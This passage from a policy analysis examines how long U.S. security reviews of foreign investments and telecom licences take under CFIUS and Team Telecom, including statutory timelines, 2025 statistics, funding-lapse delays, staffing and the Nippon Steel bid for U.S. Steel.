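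The table below shows a case that uses all the time the order allows, with time counted from the completeness determination. It assumes that nobody extends a period, an advisor objects, and officials act immediately where the order sets no deadline.

| Step | Time allowed | Day reached |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | 120 days | 120 |
| Secondary assessment | 90 days | 210 |
| Advisors say whether they object | 21 days from notification | 231 |
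| Members and advisors try to resolve objections | 30 days from the same notification | 240 |
| Members vote | No limit | 240 |
| Chair notifies the President | 7 days from the vote | 247 |
| Waiting period before the FCC can be told | At least 15 days | 262 |
| NTIA passes on the recommendation | 7 days from the chair's notice | 269 |

The advisors' 21 days fall within the 30 days for resolving objections, so they do not add to the total. The last step may overlap with the waiting period. If the chair gives NTIA the recommendation a week early and NTIA holds it until the 15 days are over, the FCC could receive it on day 262.

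The total time depends on whether the advisor and notice steps follow the 90-day assessment or have to fit inside it. The White House order can be read either way. The assessment is partly meant "to determine whether to make any recommendations", which arguably covers the whole process of reaching one. But the advisors' 21 days begin only after the committee has decided what it wants to recommend, which suggests they come after the assessment.

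The second reading is much stronger. If all the steps had to fit within 210 days, the committee would have to settle its recommendation by day 151 to leave room for an objection. An assessment that began on day 120 would then get only 31 of its 90 days. The FCC's rules also allow 210 days "plus any additional days as needed for escalated review". The FCC's figure of 238 days counts the advisors' 21 days after the assessment. The Justice Department describes "additional time built in" for complex cases in which members or advisors disagree.

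The FCC's figure is therefore consistent with the longer total. It covers cases where no advisor objects, and adds 21 days for the advisors and seven for NTIA to the 210. An objection that leads to a vote can add another 31 days. The FCC said only that cases that reach the President might take "additional weeks" and that it expected them to be rare.

A split among the members adds very little time if the advisors don't object. Suppose the members vote two to one for refusal on day 210. The chair notifies the President by day 217, and the waiting period ends on day 232, one day after the advisors' deadline. The FCC would then have the recommendation by day 239 instead of day 238. An objection from an advisor can delay a case by a month, even though advisors have no vote.

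A case can legally take longer than 269 days. The order sets no deadline for the chair to notify the advisors after the committee settles on a recommendation, for the members to hold their final vote, or for the chair to send the result to NTIA after the waiting period. There is also no limit on extensions when an applicant doesn't respond, or on how long the FCC takes to decide. The total excludes the time before the completeness determination, so an applicant that spent 150 days answering questions could wait 419 days from the first question without anyone missing a deadline.

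If the FCC hears nothing from the committee by the end of the 120 or 90 days, it may decide the application without the committee's advice, though it has to allow for the extra steps. The FCC usually defers to the security agencies, so it may be reluctant to act without them. During a secondary assessment, the committee must send the FCC an update every 30 days.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FCC has tried to save time by sending the committee fewer cases. In August 2025, it adopted its first comprehensive update to the submarine cable rules in 25 years. Under the new rules, the FCC presumes that certain applicants controlled by foreign adversaries should not get a licence.

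The FCC (2026) then voted on June 25, 2026 to exempt low-risk cables from referral to Team Telecom. By its own account, it had been referring all submarine cable applications. Under the exemption, a company would normally avoid referral by certifying that it met ten security standards. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026), the standards include having no senior officials under a foreign adversary's control, reporting security incidents within 72 hours, and not connecting to a cable that lands in an adversary's territory.

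An applicant must also have a recent record with the FCC. Until 2028, that means a cable licence granted after November 27, 2020 on condition that the company comply with a mitigation agreement. A newcomer still needs a full review. The FCC took features of the ten standards from recent mitigation agreements, and its draft order, *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), called the result "mitigation by rule". This takes standard mitigation a step further, because a company that accepts known conditions skips the review altogether.

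The agencies can still object to an exemption. The draft gave the committee, or any one member, 30 days to do so, plus another 30 in extraordinary circumstances. This period would pause if a lapse in funding prevented a member from reviewing the case. The executive order has no similar provision for its 120-day period. An objecting member would have to identify a credible concern about the particular applicant or cable, and the FCC would still make the final decision. The objection process resembles the CFIUS rule that lets one member force an investigation, but it requires more of the member.

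Cable companies worried that objections would become routine. Microsoft asked the FCC for guidance on when it would still refer a qualifying application, and a coalition of cable companies argued that broad discretion would defeat the purpose of the exemption. The FCC declined to write a fixed list of circumstances because it could not predict every threat, but it promised to refer qualifying applications only in "narrow and compelling circumstances".

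The FCC (2026) published the rules in July with a general effective date of September 25, but it indefinitely delayed the changes to its referral rule, including the exemption.

The agencies have made changes of their own. NTIA told the FCC that the agencies had recently declined to review six applications that the FCC might ordinarily have referred. It also said the standard questions had helped reviews start sooner, after an average of 22 days in six cable cases. The chair still decides, however, when an applicant's answers are complete.

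## What the records show about time taken

CFIUS reports to Congress each year how many days its cases took. Team Telecom does not appear to publish such figures regularly, so outsiders have to rely on FCC notices, budget documents and accounts from people who have handled its cases. With either committee, companies often wait longer than the legal periods suggest.

### CFIUS cases in 2025

Companies filed 207 notices in 2025 about deals that CFIUS had the power to review, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The committee investigated 114 of them, and companies withdrew three during the initial review period, which leaves about 90 that the committee cleared in that period. Companies withdrew another 58 during investigations. They refiled 51 of the 61 withdrawn notices and abandoned the other 10 deals, seven of them because the committee could find no adequate conditions or the companies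 refused its terms. The committee used its 15-day extension eight times. The President decided two cases and prohibited both deals.

The committee also handled 140 declarations and cleared 92 of them. The table shows how long the agencies took, excluding days when a lapse in government funding paused the deadlines.

| Type of case | Legal limit | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | 30.0 days | 30.1 days |
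| Notice closed in the review | 45 days | 45.0 days | 45.4 days |
| Notice closed in the investigation | 90 days from the start of the review | 91.0 days | 82.8 days |

Some of these figures exceed the limit because a period that would end on a weekend or holiday runs until the next business day.

The committee hardly ever clears a notice early in the review. If it accepted notices evenly across the working week and used every day it had, two-fifths of the deadlines would fall on a weekend and move to Monday, which would raise the average review from 45 days to 45.6. The actual average was 45.4, so across about 90 cases the agencies finished only about 20 days early in total.

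The time taken varies more among cases that closed in an investigation. At least half of them took 91 days or longer, which is the full period. The average was 82.8 days, so the other half must have averaged about 75 days or less. Once a case has passed the first deadline, then, the agencies sometimes close it when they are ready, without waiting for the next deadline.

The wait before day 1 was fairly short. The committee took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft notice and 3.44 to accept a formal one. The law allows up to 10 for each if the companies concede jurisdiction. The average for drafts includes companies that hadn't conceded jurisdiction, so the lack of a deadline in those cases doesn't seem to have caused long delays overall. These averages leave out the time companies spent answering the committee's comments.

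CFIUS says it cleared 67 percent of transactions in the first period, which is 30 days for a declaration and 45 for a notice. The 92 declarations and roughly 90 notices it cleared in that period make up 52 percent of the year's 347 filings. The 67 percent figure is presumably higher because it counts each transaction once, however many times the companies filed.

Because a refiled notice starts again at day 1, the medians understate the total time that such deals take.

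### How 2025 compares with earlier years

The totals for 2024 were almost the same, with 209 notices, 116 investigations and two presidential decisions. The main difference was that more cases needed extra time in 2025. Withdrawals during an investigation rose from 49 in 2024 to 58 in 2025. Extensions rose from none in 2022 to one in 2023, two in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

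| Year | Notices | Investigations | Share investigated | Withdrawn during investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | 46% | 21 |
| 2017 | 237 | 172 | 73% | 70 |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 69% | 64 |
| 2019 | 231 | 113 | 49% | 30 |
| 2020 | 187 | 88 | 47% | 28 |
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 48% | 72 |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 57% | 87 |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 55% | 57 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 56% | 49 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 55% | 58 |

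Over the whole decade, the committee investigated 56 percent of notices, and companies withdrew 24 percent of all notices during an investigation. The table supports the law firm Kirkland & Ellis's (2026) description of both the investigation and the practice of withdrawing and refiling as "regular phenomena".

The share of notices that went to investigation fell most sharply between 2018 and 2019, from 69 to 49 percent. Congress had added 15 days to the first period in 2018, which probably let the agencies finish many cases that would otherwise have needed an investigation. But the share was only 46 percent in 2016, under the shorter period, so other factors must matter too. Since 2020, companies have also been able to file a declaration for any deal, which has presumably removed some of the easiest cases from the table.

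### Why cases take as long as they do

Agencies may take a long time because they disagree, have too many cases, are negotiating conditions with the companies, or use whatever time the law gives them. A shorter deadline would help if officials were merely using up the time, but it could do harm if they needed it.

The clustering at the deadlines suggests that officials tend to use all the time they have. A declaration is much shorter than a notice, but both typically end on the last permitted day. If the amount of work determined how long reviews took, some simple ones would probably end on day 20 and others on day 38. Agencies may have good reasons to wait. The threat assessment might not arrive until day 30, and an agency that signs early gains nothing for itself and could miss later intelligence.

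This explanation works less well for investigations, many of which end before the limit. It also fits poorly with the 2018 change, when adding 15 days to the first period reduced the number of cases that needed a second period. That should not have happened if work simply expanded to fill the time.

The number of cases has surprisingly little to do with the share that go to investigation. Companies filed 45 percent more notices in 2021 than in 2020, but the share that went to investigation rose by only one percentage point. The total number of notices and declarations then fell from 440 in 2022 to 325 in 2024, and the share investigated barely changed. The number of cases per experienced official might matter more, but the committee's tables don't include staff numbers, so they can't be used to test this.

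Negotiation over conditions prolongs some cases. CFIUS says that in most withdrawals, it had told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. But negotiation probably doesn't explain most investigations. The committee cleared only 15 notices with a mitigation agreement in 2025, compared with 114 investigations. Covington reports that the share of notices with mitigation measures fell from 15 percent in 2023 to about 8 percent in 2024 and 2025, while investigations remained about as common. Still, some agencies may have spent weeks discussing conditions that the committee then decided it didn't need.

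Disagreement between agencies is the hardest cause of delay to measure. One member can force an investigation, but CFIUS does not publish how often this happens. Covington, which represents companies before the committee, reported in August 2026 that coordination within the government had slowed in some cases. It said senior officials at certain agencies had become more willing to challenge their own staff's recommendations, which had led to late questions and sometimes to requests that companies withdraw and refile deals that had seemed close to approval. It also said the agencies were debating whether any foreign company should be allowed to buy the only supplier of a part for an important weapons programme. In the past, a promise to keep supplying the part had usually been enough for approval.

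Covington's account is useful because it describes events that the official figures leave out, but it is one firm's impression, and a firm is likely to remember its difficult cases. The committee cleared roughly 90 notices in the review, and disagreement can't explain why those took 45 days, because a remaining objection would have sent them to an investigation.

These causes cannot be separated using the public data, partly because one often leads to another. Suppose the Energy Department's only expert on a certain kind of reactor is busy with other cases until day 40. She reads the file and raises a concern on day 43, and the department forces an investigation. The committee then spends three weeks negotiating conditions with the companies and closes the case on day 90. The annual report counts this as one more investigation. The expert's workload, the department's objection and the negotiation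 all added to the time taken, and the case might have closed on day 80 if the deadline had been earlier.

To tell the causes apart, a researcher would need to know when the threat assessment arrived in each case, when each agency signed off, and when the committee and the companies exchanged terms. The committee publishes only totals, medians and averages. The law requires it to keep companies' information confidential, including the fact that they have filed, but it could perhaps publish average times for each step without identifying anyone.

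### How funding lapses stopped the clock

Three lapses in government funding stopped CFIUS deadlines for more than 120 days. The first lasted 43 days, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and affected all federal agencies. The second lasted four days, from January 31 to February 3, 2026, and affected the Treasury and several other members. The third lasted 76 days, from February 14 to April 30, and affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security. Covington places all the lost time in 2025, but 80 of the 123 days fell in 2026.

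During the third funding lapse, every CFIUS deadline stopped because parts of the Department of Homeland Security had no funding, even though the Treasury and the other members had theirs. That lapse accounts for more than 60 percent of the lost days. It delayed the deadlines even for deals that had little to do with Homeland Security, such as the purchase of a firm that supplies only the Navy.

This shows that the committee's timetable depends on Congress funding every member. Because the law stops the clock automatically, the pause doesn't show that the committee needed Homeland Security's expertise in every case. Congress had a sensible reason for this rule. Without it, the committee might have had to clear deals while one member couldn't study them or object, and cleared deals are very hard to reopen.

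A hypothetical case shows how much time the lapses could add. Suppose the committee accepted a notice on November 17, 2025, and needed the full 90 days. Without any lapses, the case would have ended in mid-February. Because of the four-day lapse, it had reached only day 85 on February 13. The clock then stopped for 76 days, which moved the deadline to early May. The companies would have waited 170 days, but the committee would count only 90 in its figures.

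Some work may have continued while the clock was stopped. CFIUS says its members advanced cases "wherever possible", but Holland & Knight's *CFIUS Un-Tolled* says the third lapse halted the committee's operations. The lapses also delayed new filings, so some companies waited longer for day 1. After funding returned, the agencies faced a backlog. Covington found that they still handled easy cases on time but had trouble coordinating on complicated ones.

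The law firm Wiley, in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), concluded that the committee had generally cleared transactions within historic averages despite the lapses. That is a fair judgement of the officials, but some companies waited longer than the committee recorded. A review that spanned the whole of the first lapse lasted 88 calendar days, and the committee recorded it as 45.

Because the law limits each period, a shortage of time or staff may have little effect on the medians. The Treasury Department reports that the committee met every legal deadline in 2024. In 2025 the strain probably affected other figures, such as the number of extensions, which rose. The committee also asked for a full notice after 26 percent of declarations, up from 15 percent in 2024. Companies that then had to file a full notice saved no time by first spending 30 days on a declaration. Covington attributes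 the rise in these requests partly to the shutdown and partly to investors from friendly countries, who filed more declarations hoping for an easier review.

### Team Telecom before 2020

The informal Team Telecom's best-known delay was over China Mobile's application. White & Case's *Team Telecom Two-Year Anniversary* says the agencies took seven years to send the FCC their recommendation. Davis Wright Tremaine puts it at six years, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

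White & Case puts the average review between 2016 and 2019 at 260 days, even for applications that the agencies eventually cleared. China Mobile waited roughly ten times as long as a typical applicant.

A Senate subcommittee that investigated Team Telecom for a year put much of the blame on its lack of formal authority. FCC commissioners had called the process an "inextricable black hole", according to Federal News Network and MeriTalk. The subcommittee also found that Team Telecom had only three employees to review applications and monitor companies' compliance with earlier agreements, MeriTalk reports. With so few staff and no deadline, the group could have been slow even if its agencies had always agreed.

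### Team Telecom since 2020

The new deadlines seem to have helped, but less than the 120-day limit would suggest. David Plotinsky was closely involved in drafting the 2020 order and ran the Justice Department office that handles Team Telecom. He wrote in *How Team Telecom Can Conduct Faster Reviews in No-Risk Cases* (2023) that a 120-day review often took six to eight months, because the clock didn't start until the applicant had answered the committee's first questions. He also said the committee very rarely used its 90-day secondary assessment.

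Six to eight months is about 180 to 240 days, compared with the earlier average of 260. The time taken may have fallen by between three weeks and nearly three months. The comparison is rough because Plotinsky was describing his experience and White & Case was reporting an average. Plotinsky was also writing before the committee had much experience with the standard questions, which were supposed to shorten the wait.

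The FCC's *Cable Landing Licenses Granted since 2016* lists 13 new undersea cables between the United States and another country that received a licence before the April 2020 order. Judging by the dates in their file numbers, the median time from application to licence was 354 days. For the 10 such cables whose owners applied after the order and had a licence by January 2025, the median was 308 days.

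A difference of 46 days between such small groups could easily be due to chance. The slowest cases also became slower. Apricot, a cable from Guam to several Asian countries, took 908 days, and Bifrost, which links North America with Southeast Asia, took 770, while the slowest in the earlier group, a cable to Brazil called Monet, took 611. These totals include the FCC's own work, and the FCC does not identify which cables it referred to the security agencies. The list also omits applications that were still pending, so it probably understates recent delays.

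One of those pending applications was for CHI, a cable between California and Hawaii. Verizon applied in July 2024, and the committee told the FCC 428 days later, on September 26, 2025, that its initial review was under way. It sent its recommendation 294 days after that, on July 17, 2026, according to the FCC's *Non-Streamlined Submarine Cable Landing License Applications* (2026). The committee did not object to the cable, provided that the companies kept to a security agreement they had signed that month.

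CHI's review took far longer to start than the 22-day average that NTIA reported for six cable cases. The 294 days after the review began also exceed the 210 days of the two periods combined and the 269-day total for a case in which an advisor objects. In its notices, the FCC did not explain the delay. The committee may have extended a period while it waited for answers.

The funding lapses may also have slowed the committee. The executive order does not stop Team Telecom's clock during a lapse, but Homeland Security is one of the committee's three voting members. CELIA, a Caribbean cable, was under review throughout the department's 76-day lapse. The FCC learned of CELIA's initial review on December 29, 2025, and received the committee's recommendation 200 days later, on the same day as the one for CHI. Subtracting the 76 days leaves 124, which is close to the 120-day limit, though this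 may be a coincidence. For CHI, subtracting both of the longer lapses still leaves 175 days.

The table compares these cables with two sales of cable businesses. The times run from the application, so they include time that the applicants and the FCC used.

| Application | Filed | Committee's advice filed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHI cable | July 25, 2024 | July 17, 2026 | 722 |
| CELIA cable | July 30, 2025 | July 17, 2026 | 352 |
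| Transfer of control of Aqua Comms (Americas) | March 25, 2025 | November 20, 2025 | 240 |
| Transfer of control by GI DI Fortress SpinCo | April 11, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 220 |

The two sales took seven to eight months, in line with Plotinsky's estimate. The committee asked for no conditions in the Fortress case, so even an application without apparent problems can take more than 200 days. In the Aqua Comms case, the buyer had given its written commitments by September 22, 2025, according to the FCC's *Non-Streamlined Submarine Cable Landing License Applications* (2025). The FCC received the committee's advice 59 days later, and the government was without funding for 43 of those days. The agencies had probably settled most of the substantive issues before the shutdown began.

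Cable applicants also need the State Department's approval. After receiving Team Telecom's advice, the FCC sends the application to the State Department, which has 10 days to review it. This is short compared with Team Telecom's review, but it adds to the total time because it comes afterward.

These four cases are not a representative sample, and many others could have been quicker. T-Mobile's fibre deal should provide another test. The Justice Department told the FCC on August 7, 2026 that the committee had begun examining the deal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Team Telecom Probes T-Mobile’s $2B Oak Hill Fiber Deal* (2026). If the 120 days began then, they end on December 5.

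The Justice Department says the process has become faster. Its *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* reports that Team Telecom closed 102 percent more cases in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2024, but only 7 percent more than in the 2020 to 2024 fiscal years, presumably meaning their annual average. If so, the committee closed only about half as many cases in 2024 as in an average year, and much of the 2025 increase was a recovery from that low. The department adds that many of the cases closed in 2025 had been open for a long time.

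The evidence of progress is better for cables. The committee closed 20 cases involving new cables in the 2025 fiscal year without a secondary assessment. The department credits the complex negotiations it had already completed with large operators such as Google and Meta. Once the agencies have agreed on terms for one cable, they can presumably reuse much of that work for the next. The department also says simpler information requirements have shortened reviews, but it gives no figures in days, and it made the claim in a request to Congress for money.

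### Staff, caseload and the Known Investor pilot

A committee that needs several agencies to agree can be delayed by any one of them that has too few staff. Each member of CFIUS has its own budget. The Treasury's 2027 budget request includes more CFIUS staff, and the department says it has encouraged the other members to request the resources they need, but it cannot require them to do so or require Congress to approve the requests.

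One Justice Department office works on both CFIUS and Team Telecom. The department says the office's workload has grown every year since its last permanent staff increase, in fiscal year 2020. In 2025 the office completed 20 percent more CFIUS cases than the year before and took over work from the FBI and the department's Civil Division. It was also monitoring a record 209 security agreements, which add work long after a case closes because officials have to check that companies are keeping their promises. Meanwhile, the number of positions in the wider National Security Division fell from 359 in 2025 to 321 in 2026, and the department has requested only 325 for 2027.

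The department also reports that 45 percent of the CFIUS declarations it co-led resulted in a full filing, which is the longer route, compared with 26 percent of those led by other agencies. The difference might reflect a staff shortage, but the department also leads most cases involving sensitive personal data, which may need closer study.

Covington describes a wider loss of experienced career officials across the government. Those who remain must also run newer programmes, such as controls on American investment abroad and on foreign access to Americans' data. Covington says that, as a result, proposed conditions are less well developed and take longer to negotiate. CFIUS compliance staff made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. Covington thinks the drop was mostly due to staff losses, new responsibilities and a pause on spending and travel.

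To make better use of its staff, the Treasury created an Office of Research and Analysis in 2025, where scientists and engineers study transactions for the committee. This might reduce the time spent waiting for technical advice from elsewhere, but CFIUS has not yet published evidence on this.

The Treasury launched the Known Investor pilot in 2025 to carry out President Trump's instruction to create a "fast track" for investors from allied and partner countries. Investors in the pilot give the committee detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file, so the agencies can study them when no deadline is running.

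This should help most with the threat assessment, since the agencies still have to examine the American business in each deal. Covington expects them to do so just as thoroughly for a known investor. It also points out that the committee already knows many of the companies that file often, so officials may learn little from the pilot.

Covington called the pilot's results mixed as of August 2026. Joining took considerable time and information, and the firm had not yet seen faster or more predictable reviews for companies that joined. The Treasury has asked for public comment on the programme and on other ways to streamline reviews, as Wiley explains in *CFIUS Seeks Comment on Known Investor Program*. One useful test of the programme would be whether known investors get answers well before day 45, since almost no one else does.

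## What happens when agencies cannot agree

CFIUS's published figures do not show disputes between agencies. The best public evidence of one comes from Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, because the companies sued the government and filed the committee's letters in court. Much of what outsiders know about each agency's position, however, comes from officials who spoke to reporters, nearly always anonymously.

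### The bid for U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.1 billion. The United Steelworkers, a union with many members in Pennsylvania, opposed the sale. Both parties badly wanted to win that state in the 2024 presidential election.

The companies filed their notice on March 11, 2024, and CFIUS accepted it on March 26, according to U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel's *Petition for Review* (2025). President Biden had already said, on March 14, that it was "vital" for U.S. Steel to remain domestically owned. CFIUS opened an investigation at the end of the 45-day review. The companies then offered to accept conditions, and withdrew and refiled their notice. The second case was due to end by September 23, so it must have begun in late June, as the first neared its deadline.

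On August 23, the companies asked to refile again. Eight days later, on the Saturday of a holiday weekend, CFIUS sent them a 17-page letter describing its security concerns and gave them one business day to respond. The companies say this was the first time CFIUS had set out those concerns. They replied with 100 pages and later sent a draft security agreement. CFIUS allowed the refiling on September 17, and a third review began a week later, which moved the deadline past the election.

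The third review also led to an investigation. *Despite revamped proposals, Nippon Steel deal on track to be blocked* (Alper, 2024) quotes from a copy of a December 14 letter in which CFIUS wrote that it had "not yet reached consensus" on whether the companies' proposals would resolve the risk. CFIUS referred the case to the President on December 23, again citing a lack of consensus. The companies say CFIUS did not mention a recommendation in its letter to them.

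*Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel Corporation* (Biden, 2025) prohibited the deal on January 3 and gave the companies 30 days to abandon it. They sued three days after the order. The government postponed enforcement so that the courts could consider the challenge, according to TRT World's *Biden admin delays enforcing order blocking Nippon Steel, US Steel deal* (2025).

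On April 7, while the lawsuit was at an early stage, Trump ordered CFIUS to review the deal from scratch within 45 days (*Memorandum on Review of the Proposed United States Steel Corporation Acquisition*, 2025). The committee reported on May 21. According to an unnamed White House official quoted by Air Freight News, its members were still not unanimous, but most thought conditions could probably address any risks.

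President Trump, who had also promised to block the sale, allowed it on June 13 on condition that the companies sign and comply with a security agreement. In the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), he kept Biden's finding that the buyer might threaten national security, but added that conditions could adequately reduce the threat. The final terms gave the government a perpetual "golden share", according to the law firm Weil (2025). Such a share gives its holder special rights, typically a veto over certain company decisions. Nippon Steel had raised its promised investment from $2.7 billion in late 2024 to $14 billion.

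### Where the time went

| Stage | Dates | Days | Main reason for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the notice | March 11 to March 26, 2024 | 15 | Ordinary processing |
| First filing | March 26 to late June | About 90 | Full legal period |
| Second filing | Late June to September 24 | About 92 | Refiling |
| Third filing | September 24 to December 23 | 90 | Refiling, disagreement and probably the election |
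| Biden's decision | December 23 to January 3, 2025 | 11 | President's decision period |
| Prohibition and lawsuit | January 3 to April 7 | 94 | Litigation and a change of President |
| New review | April 7 to May 21 | 44 | President Trump's order |
| Trump's decision | May 21 to June 13 | 23 | President's decision and final terms |

The whole process took 459 days. The White House says CFIUS received the notice on March 14, which would make it 456.

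The first filing took 90 days, no longer than an ordinary investigation can take, so there is little reason to attribute that time to disagreement. The two refilings added about 182 days. The companies requested both, but they would have had no reason to if CFIUS had been ready to clear the deal. The agencies' failure to agree therefore probably caused some of the added time.

Politics may also explain some of it. Bloomberg's *Biden Decision on US Steel Deal Followed Divide in His Orbit* (2025) cites an unnamed person who said the administration had loosely planned to announce a decision in September and again in early December. If so, the White House was prepared to end the case before the agencies had used all their time.

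Most of the 172 days after the referral were due to decisions by two Presidents and the lawsuit. The agencies still disagreed during the new review but finished it in 44 days. They already knew the deal well, which must have helped. President Trump had also asked for each agency's position and reasons, so the committee could finish without consensus.

### Which agencies took which side

The table gives the positions that officials reportedly took before Biden's decision. All of them come from unnamed sources.

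| Agency | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Treasury, State and Defense | Conditions could deal with the risk |
| Trade Representative | The risk was too great |
| Energy | The risk was too great, or at least a concern |
| Commerce | Unclear; accounts differ |
| Justice | Warned that opposing the deal could lead to a lawsuit |
| Homeland Security; Science and Technology Policy | No position reported in the accounts cited here |

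The accounts describe the same broad division but differ on the details. Bernard (2024), in *Final Thoughts*, summarised a Financial Times report that Treasury, State and Defense saw no security risk. Bloomberg reported that the members accepted there was a risk but disagreed about whether conditions could reduce it enough. Bloomberg also said Commerce had left its position ambiguous, while a source told CNN (2025) that Commerce officials had concerns about the deal. In a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2025), unnamed officials said senior Commerce officials were among those with doubts about blocking the deal.

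U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel believed that about two-thirds of the agencies found their proposed terms sufficient, and that perhaps only one did not. The companies were suing to overturn the result and relied partly on press reports, so their account is weak evidence of how the agencies were split.

The Trade Representative's office worried about a world glut of steel. It thought the Japanese government might press Nippon Steel to protect jobs in Japan by cutting production in the United States, Stars and Stripes reported. The companies offered to maintain production capacity at most of their plants for ten years, but opponents replied that a company can maintain a plant's capacity without running it.

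Tatiana Sullivan, a former CFIUS official at the Defense Department, told Alper that the committee was concerned because it could not predict markets, not because it had evidence that Nippon Steel would intentionally do harm. The agencies seem to have disagreed mainly about how far to trust a promise about future production and whether a decline in ordinary steelmaking threatened national security. More time would not necessarily settle these questions, which may be why the agencies still disagreed after three filings.

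The referral also shows how much weight CFIUS gives to consensus. Treasury reportedly favoured letting the deal proceed and might have tried to treat a majority as a decision, but it referred the case instead. It may have had little choice, because Commerce was co-leading the review and would also have had to sign the certificate to Congress.

### How a dispute looks from outside

Companies cannot observe the agencies' disagreements directly, but they can notice changes in how the committee treats them. In this case, CFIUS first detailed its concerns 158 days after accepting the notice and sent its second long letter nine days before the final deadline. Covington has linked late questions in other cases to senior officials challenging their own staff's recommendations. Late questions can also have other causes, such as new intelligence or an incomplete answer from the company.

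The committee did not answer the companies' offer of conditions. The companies say its staff told them on October 16 that the staff lacked authority even to comment on the draft agreement. Disagreement within the committee could explain this, because the lead agency cannot propose terms until the committee approves them. The companies' explanation, that the President had already made up his mind, could also be true.

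CFIUS's December letter listed four meetings and three phone calls with the companies since early September, according to Alper. The companies say that officials mostly listened, and that the deputy secretaries asked no questions on a December 20 call. Some officials blamed Nippon Steel for the lack of progress because they thought it had repeatedly failed to offer a meaningful plan. Frequent meetings are therefore poor evidence that a deal is close to approval, and officials' silence about an offer does not prove that the offer was good.

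Refiling is too common to be strong evidence of a dispute by itself. The slow response to the second request is better evidence. CFIUS ordinarily agrees to such requests, but it took 25 days to answer this one, possibly because officials were still deciding whether to end the case in September.

A formal 15-day extension can also be a sign of a dispute, though the lead agency may want one because of some other emergency. CFIUS did not use one here, and the "extension" that newspapers reported in September was a new filing.

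The clearest sign that the agencies disagree is a referral in which the committee reports no consensus. By then, the companies have at most 15 days left to persuade the President. Nippon Steel made another offer on December 30, a week after the referral, and the companies say they received no response.

### Why disputes in Team Telecom are harder to see

The White House's *Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* (2020), the order that created the formal Team Telecom, restricts the disclosure of applicants' information and the agencies' analysis of it. Only the chair, or a member the chair authorises, may speak for the committee to the FCC or the applicant. The order doesn't require anyone to tell the FCC or the applicant how the members voted. A refusal passed by two votes to one could therefore look the same to the FCC as a unanimous one.

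CFIUS and Team Telecom both have strict confidentiality rules, but referring a CFIUS case to the President can lead to a public order. A contested Team Telecom case ends with a recommendation to the FCC, and the companies involved may never learn that the agencies disagreed. They are therefore less likely to reveal the dispute in a lawsuit.

Delay is weak evidence that agencies disagree. A disagreement could explain the unusually long review of the CHI cable, but so could unanswered questions, the funding lapses or slow negotiations.

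Conflicts with CFIUS can be just as hard to see. The order lets Team Telecom share information and analysis with CFIUS when both are reviewing the same deal, but it doesn't require them to reach the same result. Bressie describes the Justice Department withholding its agreement in CFIUS until Team Telecom had finished, which suggests one way to avoid a conflict. If Justice wants an American company to keep control of a network after a foreign buyer takes over, it can settle that condition in Team Telecom before it agrees to clear the purchase in CFIUS. The public would see two consistent decisions, perhaps after a long wait.

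### Passing the dispute up or taking a vote

CFIUS passes a dispute to the President, while Team Telecom's members can settle it by majority vote. The best argument for sending disputes to the President is accountability. When agencies have the same facts and still disagree, the choice is largely about how much risk the country should accept and what it should give up to reduce that risk. An elected President has a better claim to make that choice than a group of departments, and voters know whom to hold responsible.

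The prospect of a referral also gives the agencies a reason to compromise. The law firm Linklaters says CFIUS "works very hard" to reach consensus. Michael Leiter, a lawyer who handles CFIUS cases, told CNN that the U.S. Steel case was an outlier, and the small number of presidential decisions supports his view.

Escalating a dispute to the President makes politics more likely to affect the decision, especially if the President has already taken a side. An agency that agrees with the President can keep objecting until the case reaches the White House. In Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, Bloomberg reported that opposition from the Trade Representative and Energy gave Biden "what he needed". Two unnamed officials told the Washington Post that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen worried that the committee's apolitical reputation could suffer if the President rejected the bid without clear evidence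 of a security risk.

Escalation may not settle a dispute for long, either. President Trump reopened the case 94 days after Biden's decision, the first time a President had reopened a review closed by a predecessor, according to Weil.

A vote prevents one determined agency from prolonging a case. It also makes it harder for a minority to use the President's known views to block a deal, because the members who favour approval don't need the minority's consent.

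The majority may overrule the agency that knows most about the issue. Suppose Defense opposes an undersea cable because its route passes near an area where American submarines operate. Justice and Homeland Security think restricting which ships can repair the cable would be enough, and they outvote Defense. The order gives Defense's vote no extra weight, even on a military question.

It is not always obvious which agency knows most. In the U.S. Steel case, Defense was best placed to judge what the armed forces needed, and it reportedly thought conditions on the deal would be enough. The Trade Representative, who knew more about foreign governments' support for their steelmakers, reportedly disagreed. Under a rule of deferring to the expert agency, someone would first have had to decide whether this was mainly a military or a trade question.

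A vote among the nine CFIUS members might not have been decisive either. Three reportedly favoured letting the deal proceed with conditions and two opposed it. Five votes would have made a majority, so the result would have depended on the other four members, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security and the science office. If the companies were right that two-thirds of the members supported the deal, it would have passed six to three, and the committee could have moved on to negotiating terms.

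Voting would not have removed politics, because the President appointed nearly all the members. Team Telecom's rules also let the President intervene before the most contentious recommendations reach the FCC, but if the President does nothing, the majority's recommendation goes ahead. That seems better for most disputes, because it lets the agencies finish while still allowing the President to take responsibility for an exceptional case. Its main weakness is secrecy, because the public may never know if the President privately persuades a member to change sides, whereas Biden had to sign a public order.

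## Whether joint sign-off makes a review more careful

Several agencies can agree on a wrong answer, even after a long dispute. A careful committee has to find the real dangers among its cases, let harmless cases through without needless delay, and check afterwards that companies keep the conditions they accepted. A rule that improves one of these can make another worse.

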